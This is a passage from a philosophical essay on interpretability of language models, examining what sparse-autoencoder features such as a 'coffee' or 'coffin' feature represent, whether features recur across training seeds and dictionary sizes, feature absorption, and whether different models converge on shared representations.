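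Her best reply is to use further experiments to settle the question, which can sometimes be done without much help from a theory. The main coffee feature could in principle have represented a few letters too, but the Japanese word for coffee shares no letters with the English one. The translation is therefore strong evidence against spelling, and theorists who disagree about what representation is can still agree on that. The equivalent test for the layer 29 feature would be easy, because in German coffee is "Kaffee" and a coffin is a "Sarg".

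Räz recommends looking for agreement between independent methods, as Eronen does for unobservable entities. For example, one method creates an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, while another starts from pictures that people have chosen to illustrate a concept. Räz adds that combined methods are only as reliable as the individual methods. He also suggests building artificial datasets in which researchers have labelled each object and its parts and textures, which would give them more control over how the examples differ.

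Such experiments can separate two contents only if some possible case fits one and not the other, and the researchers think of it. Räz discusses a network whose units seem to detect aeroplanes in photographs. He says the network may see "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane. Both descriptions cover the same part of the image, so matching a unit's activity to that part won't show which one the unit represents. Räz compares this with Quine's view that the evidence can leave a word's reference indeterminate. A photograph of a shiny tube that isn't a plane might help, but someone could then propose a third description that fits both photographs.

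The right description may also be missing from the list. Van Fraassen called this the problem of a bad lot, because the best of a set of bad explanations may still be false. Räz applies the point to methods that compare a unit with a fixed list of concepts. Automatic labeling doesn't use a fixed list, but it can still miss the right description. For a feature in layer 1 of Llama, o4-mini wrote "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", which names both topics but doesn't mention the letters the two words share.

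More experiments often allow researchers to reject a label or choose a better one, but they may not resolve the case of the feature that is active on "cup of poison" and promotes wine. Further tests might reveal a single content that fits both its activity and its effects. If they don't, researchers will have to decide whether to go by the activity or the effects, and they can't settle that by experimenting on the feature.

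### Four things that "concept" can mean

So far the question has been which concept a feature represents, but "concept" is ambiguous too. It can name at least four things:

| "Concept" names | Example | Evidence that would connect a feature to it |
|---|---|---|
| A property in the world | Being coffee | The feature signals coffee however the text describes it |
| The meaning of a word | What "exposure" means in photography | The feature distinguishes this meaning from others |
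| A human category | A way of sorting drinks that people use and can discuss | The feature sorts drinks as people do |
| An ability to think | Recognising coffee and inferring that it may keep someone awake | The feature contributes to such recognition and inference |

A feature can be connected to one of these and not to another. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature with the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on "exposure" to loud noise and to new ideas, but also on the "exposure" of a photograph. When they turned the feature down, the model wrote about the "way a picture looks" in a sentence about camera settings instead of using the word "exposure". The feature seems connected to the word rather than to any one of its meanings.

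The first sense is usually enough for a minimal claim that a feature represents coffee. The researcher is saying that the feature signals a certain property or topic, and she doesn't have to claim that the network sorts drinks as people do or can think about coffee.

### Concepts that people lack

According to Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Words beginning with 'coff'" qualifies, since anyone who does crosswords could use it. Ronge and colleagues treat the coffin feature as a setback for the aim of finding features that resemble human concepts. But by Freiesleben's definition, the feature may still represent a human concept, though not the one in its label. Their complaint makes more sense if the aim was to find features that represent what a text is about.

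Freiesleben thinks that networks also learn concepts that people don't have. He argues from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. For example, an image classifier that recognises a panda may call it a gibbon after researchers add noise that nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a network may be using patterns that are reliable in ordinary images but that people don't use. Freiesleben's example is a texture typical of sweaters. He speculates that the concepts useful for prediction probably include many more that people don't use than ones they do.

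In this argument, "concept" has to mean a property in the world, because the texture isn't a human category or the meaning of any word. This makes the disquotational reading hard to apply, since it works only for claims that a researcher can put into words. She can say "This feature represents a texture that nobody has named", but she can't yet say which texture it is. If she studies it, names it and teaches the name to colleagues, it becomes a human concept by Freiesleben's definition. He leaves open whether people could understand every such pattern even in principle.

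If a network represents something that people can't comprehend, Räz calls it non-conceptual content and says that it corresponds to no concept. He and Freiesleben needn't disagree about any network, because Freiesleben lets "concept" apply to properties that nobody has a category for, while Räz reserves the word for what people can grasp.

Automatic labels make it hard to spot features that don't represent a human concept. One feature in layer 15 of Llama is active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens, yet o4-mini gave it a label about climate change. The feature might represent something that nobody has a word for, or it might represent nothing.

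### Extension and meaning

The second sense matters most to Räz. He relies on a distinction that goes back to Frege, between a concept's extension (the things it applies to) and its meaning. He thinks a network has the meaning of "cat" only if it represents some of the relevant connections, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. He doesn't require anything more demanding, such as consciousness.

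Räz accepts that networks learn some connections of this kind. For example, a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars apparently learned to detect aeroplanes, because aeroplanes are relevant to both. But people have to identify the concept from a limited set of images, and many meanings fit any such set. He concludes that the methods for detecting concepts are unreliable. In an earlier draft, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), he wrote that our ability to identify concepts is "severely limited".

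This conclusion weakens some claims more than others. A researcher who only wants to detect aeroplanes may not care whether the network's feature means "plane" or "shiny tube with horizontal bars", so long as every shiny tube it is shown is a plane. The difference would matter to her if the detector were used near a pipe factory, where it could mistake pipes for planes. It also matters if she claims that the network has the concept of an aeroplane in the sense that involves meaning.

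### Features as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz need the fourth sense. They argue that features give a language model a basic form of what they call conceptual understanding, which means that the model connects the many ways in which something can appear. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active whether people name the Golden Gate Bridge, describe it as the orange bridge in San Francisco, or show a picture of it.

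They recognise that this could also be true of a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. To rule these out, they cite Anthropic's finding that the feature was most active only when the bridge itself was present. They also point out that when the feature was turned up, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

The first of these findings is good evidence against contents that are too broad. It is less useful for ruling out a different description of the same thing, such as "the best-known bridge in San Francisco". This hardly matters if we only want to know which bridge the feature signals. But it does matter to what the model understands, because someone who thinks of the bridge only under that description might not know that it crosses the Golden Gate.

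Beckmann and Queloz draw on links between features as well as single features. They describe how a strongly active feature for cats can lead later parts of the model to activate features for mammals, fur and pointed ears. They connect this with a philosophical tradition according to which nobody grasps the concept "bachelor" without also grasping its connections to "man" and "unmarried". These links are better evidence of an ability to think than a feature that merely groups inputs. The coffin feature, for example, groups coffee shops with coffins, but that doesn't suggest that the model understands either.

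On some views, such links may fall short. Freiesleben reports that Florian Boge thinks networks develop only proxies for concepts. In certain contexts, a proxy plays the same part in inferences as the concept would, but it doesn't capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Beckmann and Queloz accept that not every feature matches a human concept, and that a model's understanding is radically unlike a person's. To decide between them and Boge, researchers would need to find out how far the links extend. They could test, for instance, whether a model that connects cats with fur in ordinary sentences still does so when the text is about a hairless breed.

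A feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge even if Boge is right. A smoke alarm signals fire but can't infer anything about fire, and a feature might signal the bridge in a network that could do little else with the information. Researchers therefore need evidence about the model's inferences, as well as about the feature, to move from "This feature represents the bridge" to "The model understands what the bridge is".

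## When two features count as the same

A claim that a feature represents coffee is about a feature as well as a concept, so anyone who makes it needs a way to tell that feature from others and to recognise it when it occurs again.

The criterion for counting two features as the same matters to an entity realist because a single steering experiment changes one state of the network on one occasion, whereas "the coffee feature" names a type that may be present on many tokens in many texts. Drayson complained that Nanay's version of entity realism doesn't extend to types. Within a single dictionary, researchers can simply say that two states are of the same type if the same direction, $d_j$, is present in both. This criterion is exact and doesn't rely on a theory of content, but it takes the dictionary for granted, and another training run might have produced a different one.

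### The same data with a different seed

An SAE begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, changing only the seed between them. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

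Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions. For directions of length one, this is

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = d_i \cdot d'_j$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on Pythia. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features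 in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine above 0.2, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But "the same feature" here can only mean a sufficiently similar one, because identity is transitive and matching isn't. If three directions in a plane point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are perpendicular.

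Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest feature in the other dictionary was active on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

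The overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Those SAEs used the penalty on the sum of feature strengths, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than the Top-K method. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

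A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the features that recur are also the ones that matter most. The study used 96 Top-K SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because the model and dictionary size were different and only the decoder directions had to match. Recurrence also varied widely between features, with about 52 per cent recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent.

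Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the model. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features. The coffin feature, which is active on the token "coff", is therefore of a kind that often does not recur.

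### Different axes for the same space

Two dictionaries can contain different individual directions and still describe the same part of the activation space. In the same way, surveyors could record positions in a field by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west, and either system could correctly describe every position.

Cosine matching can miss this sort of agreement. A direction equally close to three perpendicular directions has a cosine of

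$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

with each of them. It would match none of them at a threshold of 0.7, although it lies entirely within the space that they span.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. The unstable features in one dictionary rarely had individual matches in the others, but the space they spanned was much the same in every run. The researchers also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80. The features in the plane had a match in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane better than chance.

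If this explanation is right, the unstable features are more than noise, but a researcher who says that one of them represents a concept may be describing an axis that the SAE happened to learn. She might do better to attribute the content to the whole space. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively occupied about 60 per cent of the available dimensions by the study's measure, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones, so the whole space is much too big to stand for one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

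### Making dictionaries agree

Some researchers treat this instability as a defect to fix. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that Top-K SAEs can reach an agreement of about 0.80, where 1 means identical dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder's single formula with a separate search for the best few features for each activation, and reports much more consistent dictionaries for both language and vision models.

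Consistency is desirable, but researchers could get perfect consistency just by always using the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They therefore suspect that an earlier success in matching features between the layers of Gemma 2 depended partly on this choice.

Better evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know which features they put in. *Beyond SAEs* reports nearly perfect recovery in such tests. But the tests assume that the activations are sums of a few definite features, and part of the dispute is whether real networks work like that.

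Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers retrain the language model together with the SAE and keep the dictionary's directions perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique description in terms of the features. The retrained model may be easier to study, but this doesn't show that the original model had those features, because retraining changed the network to fit the dictionary.

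### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if none of its units can be divided into smaller ones.

In one study, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, then moved individual features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the feature was repeating information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose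 nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

Missing features are not a serious problem for a realist, since an incomplete list can still be correct. A realist has more trouble explaining why a larger dictionary sometimes merges features instead of adding or dividing them. Suppose a network has separate directions for three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might list these six, but a larger one might list all nine combinations, such as "blue square".

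The reason lies in the SAE's penalty. Let $b$ and $q$ be perpendicular directions of length one for "blue" and "square". We can write the activation for a blue square in two ways:

$$b + q = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{b+q}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The left side uses two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. The right side uses one feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the activation perfectly, so training favours the combined feature, which has the lower total, if the dictionary has room for it. The number of features goes from six to nine even though the network hasn't changed.

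Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions with labels such as science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model the labels of a feature's components, it picked out the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so the Einstein feature may include something that its components leave out.

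A feature that can be fully broken down into other features could still be real, just as a water molecule is real although it consists of atoms. Whether it counts as a separate feature depends on whether the network treats the combination as a unit. If the parts of the Einstein direction fully explain how later layers respond to it, "the Einstein feature" may only be a convenient abbreviation. There is a better reason to count it as a separate feature if later layers respond in some specific way that the parts don't explain, perhaps by promoting the word "relativity". We can't tell which is the case just from an SAE having listed the direction.

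### When one feature absorbs another

Feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one SAE with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and words starting with a lowercase one. Researchers can use the pair instead of a single feature, as long as they know about both.

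Absorption is easier to miss. In an SAE for Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", though the model could still spell "short" correctly. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small part of the direction for "starts with S".

The cause is again the penalty. Because "short" always starts with "S", the SAE can use one fewer feature by including the information about the first letter in the feature for the word. Chanin and colleagues checked that the model was using this information. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. But when they first took out the part of the feature's direction that carried this information, removing the rest had little effect.

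They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their figures are probably too low, because they counted only cases in which the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

This complicates the accuracy-condition reading. On the stricter version, which counts misses as errors, a feature that represents words starting with "S" is inaccurate when it is inactive on "short", even though the network has made no mistake. The network still has the information and uses it, and the direction for "starts with S" is partly present in the activation. Only the SAE encoder's output for that feature is zero. So before researchers say that a model has misrepresented something, they need to check that the SAE didn't cause the miss. The coffin feature, for example, may seem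 inactive on "coffee" only because another feature has absorbed that case.

### Features in an untrained network

SAEs can also produce convincing features for an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained SAEs on both, then automatically generated labels for the features and scored the labels. The scores were often similar, especially for larger models. When they instead fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

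An SAE can find features even in a random network, because each token always enters the network as the same list of numbers. A direction can therefore track a particular word even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They suggest that the SAE features might accurately reflect the simple processing that a random network does.

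If so, the features are real in a modest sense, but it is doubtful whether they represent anything. Theories of representation disagree about this, although the label and its score would be the same on all of them. On a simple informational theory, a direction that reliably tracks the word "short" represents that word even in a random network. A teleological theorist would deny this because no selection process has given the direction a function, and a use-based theorist would probably find no suitable use for it in the random layers that follow.

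Stability is better at separating trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many labels still scored well. But success on other tests may depend less on learned features than researchers have assumed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fixed parts of the SAE at random values. When they used the five most useful features to classify text, these partly random SAEs came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones.

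### In the model or only in the description

A feature that only one dictionary lists still exists in the model in the sense that every direction in activation space exists. These directions include an unlimited number that no SAE will ever list, and many of them would have some effect if we steered with them. A realist about features has to make the stronger claim that the network's own processing singles out the feature's direction from the others near it.

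Failure to recur across SAEs trained with different seeds is only weak evidence against a feature being real. An SAE's dictionary has limited room, so one run may leave out a real feature that another includes. Recurrence is better evidence that a feature is real, but it falls short of Eronen's notion of robustness, which requires independent methods. SAEs with different seeds share the same objective and may all make the same mistake, as the results on absorption show.

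A match is more convincing when it comes from a different kind of method. Chanin and colleagues identified the direction for "starts with S" by training a probe on words whose first letter they already knew, so the result didn't depend on an SAE's penalty. If a probe finds much the same direction as a feature from a single dictionary, and the later layers use that direction in ordinary text, the other dictionaries have probably missed it. If other dictionaries recover the surrounding space but not the direction, and nothing in the network distinguishes it from its neighbours, the direction is probably part of the description only, not of the network.

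Barez and colleagues recommend calling an SAE's dictionary one valid approximate decomposition, not the true features. This is a sensible default, but some decompositions are better than others. For example, a dictionary that obscures the information the model uses to spell "short" describes the model less well in that respect than one that doesn't.

### Do different models converge?

Lee and colleagues mention some evidence that SAEs trained on different models find common concepts and organise them in similar ways, but they add that the details depend on the text used to train the SAE. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found using chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

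Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the boldest claim of this kind in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported that models' activations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model processes text and another processes images. They suggested that the models are all approximating the structure of a single underlying reality.

Their method compares patterns of similarity instead of individual features. If $f(x)$ is a model's activation for an input $x$, one way to measure how similarly it treats two inputs is

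$$K_f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

Two models are aligned to the extent that $K_f$ is high for the same pairs in both. This is a sensible way to compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, but it doesn't compare individual directions. Rotating all of a model's activations in the same way would change each direction but leave every value of $K_f$ the same, so two models could be perfectly aligned without sharing any particular direction.

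Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment between two models doesn't show what either model represents. The models may have states that respond to the same things, but this doesn't show which of those things the states represent and which responses are errors. According to Landau and Keren, researchers would also need to identify the vehicles of representation, explain how they contribute to success and failure, and show how later parts of the model use them. They allow that learning, not just evolution, might give a state the function it needs to represent something.

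Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 argument by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some agreement about local patterns remained. Landau and Keren think the remaining evidence is compatible with a weaker hypothesis, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

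### The case for structure

A structuralist could reply that Landau and Keren expect too much of individual states. John Worrall answered Laudan's list of discarded theories by suggesting that scientists often give up a theory's entities but keep its mathematical structure. This is almost the reverse of Hacking's advice to believe in entities and remain uncommitted about theories. Applied to neural networks, Worrall's view would mean trusting the pattern of relations among activations more than any particular list of features. The results on seeds give this some support, since the space spanned by the unstable features recurs even when the features don't.

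In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) distinguishes several versions of structuralism that could apply here. Structural realists hold that the structures exist in the world and that networks discover them, while structural idealists regard them as constructions that help us organise experience and make predictions. Structuralists also disagree about whether features exist. Eliminative structuralists think that only the structure exists, while non-eliminative ones accept features but define each by its position in the structure.

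On the last view, features in two different models would both be coffee features if each stood in the right relations to the features for tea, caffeine and breakfast in its own model, even if their directions didn't match. But these relations can't always distinguish between two features. If the relations of "left" and "right" to everything else in a model were perfectly symmetrical, we could swap the two without changing the structure.

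Culcu says that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect models with different designs to converge. This seems right, but an idealist can also expect convergence when the models have similar data and training. Van Fraassen made much the same point about microscopes. Agreement between text and image models is therefore more interesting than agreement between two language models, though people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Culcu classified five papers on machine learning, placing three under structural idealism and none under structural realism. We can't conclude much about the field from so few papers classified by one person.

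Structure also leaves open what a model represents. Suppose that the distances between a model's activations for cities roughly match the distances between the cities. They might also match how often people mention the cities together, since people often write about neighbouring places in the same text. A structural theorist could try to separate the two relations by finding cities that are close together but rarely appear in the same text. That would be a good test of which relations the activations match, but to conclude that the model represents those relations, she would still have to assume that this match gives the activations their content.

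### What a minimal reading can carry

A minimal reading can express some claims about shared features without this assumption. For example, a researcher can say that two models, A and B, both have features that represent coffee:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(x \text{ is in A} \wedge y \text{ is in B} \wedge x \text{ represents coffee} \wedge y \text{ represents coffee})$$

The claim that feature $x$ in one model and feature $y$ in another represent the same concept is a pair of ordinary representation claims, one about each feature. It doesn't require $x$ and $y$ to have similar directions or positions. Alignment between the models is not enough to establish it, so a researcher needs evidence about each feature.

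The count of more than 150 coffee features in Llama 3.1 8B depends on a particular set of SAEs, and a larger set might have produced a different number. A minimal reading leaves both "feature" and "represents" open, so a researcher who says that the model itself has 150 coffee features needs to add a way of counting them. She can count directions by how the network processes them without a theory of content, but counting by label already uses their supposed contents to decide how many there are.

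The claim that models converge on the structure of reality is much stronger than the claim that they agree in content. Two models might agree because both learned the same error from the same books, so their agreement doesn't show that the content is accurate. A researcher can still say that both models represent Austin as the capital of Texas, and that Austin is the capital. She can check this modest form of agreement with reality one fact at a time, but she would need a theory of what gives activations their content before she could infer such agreement from the overall similarity of the models' activations.
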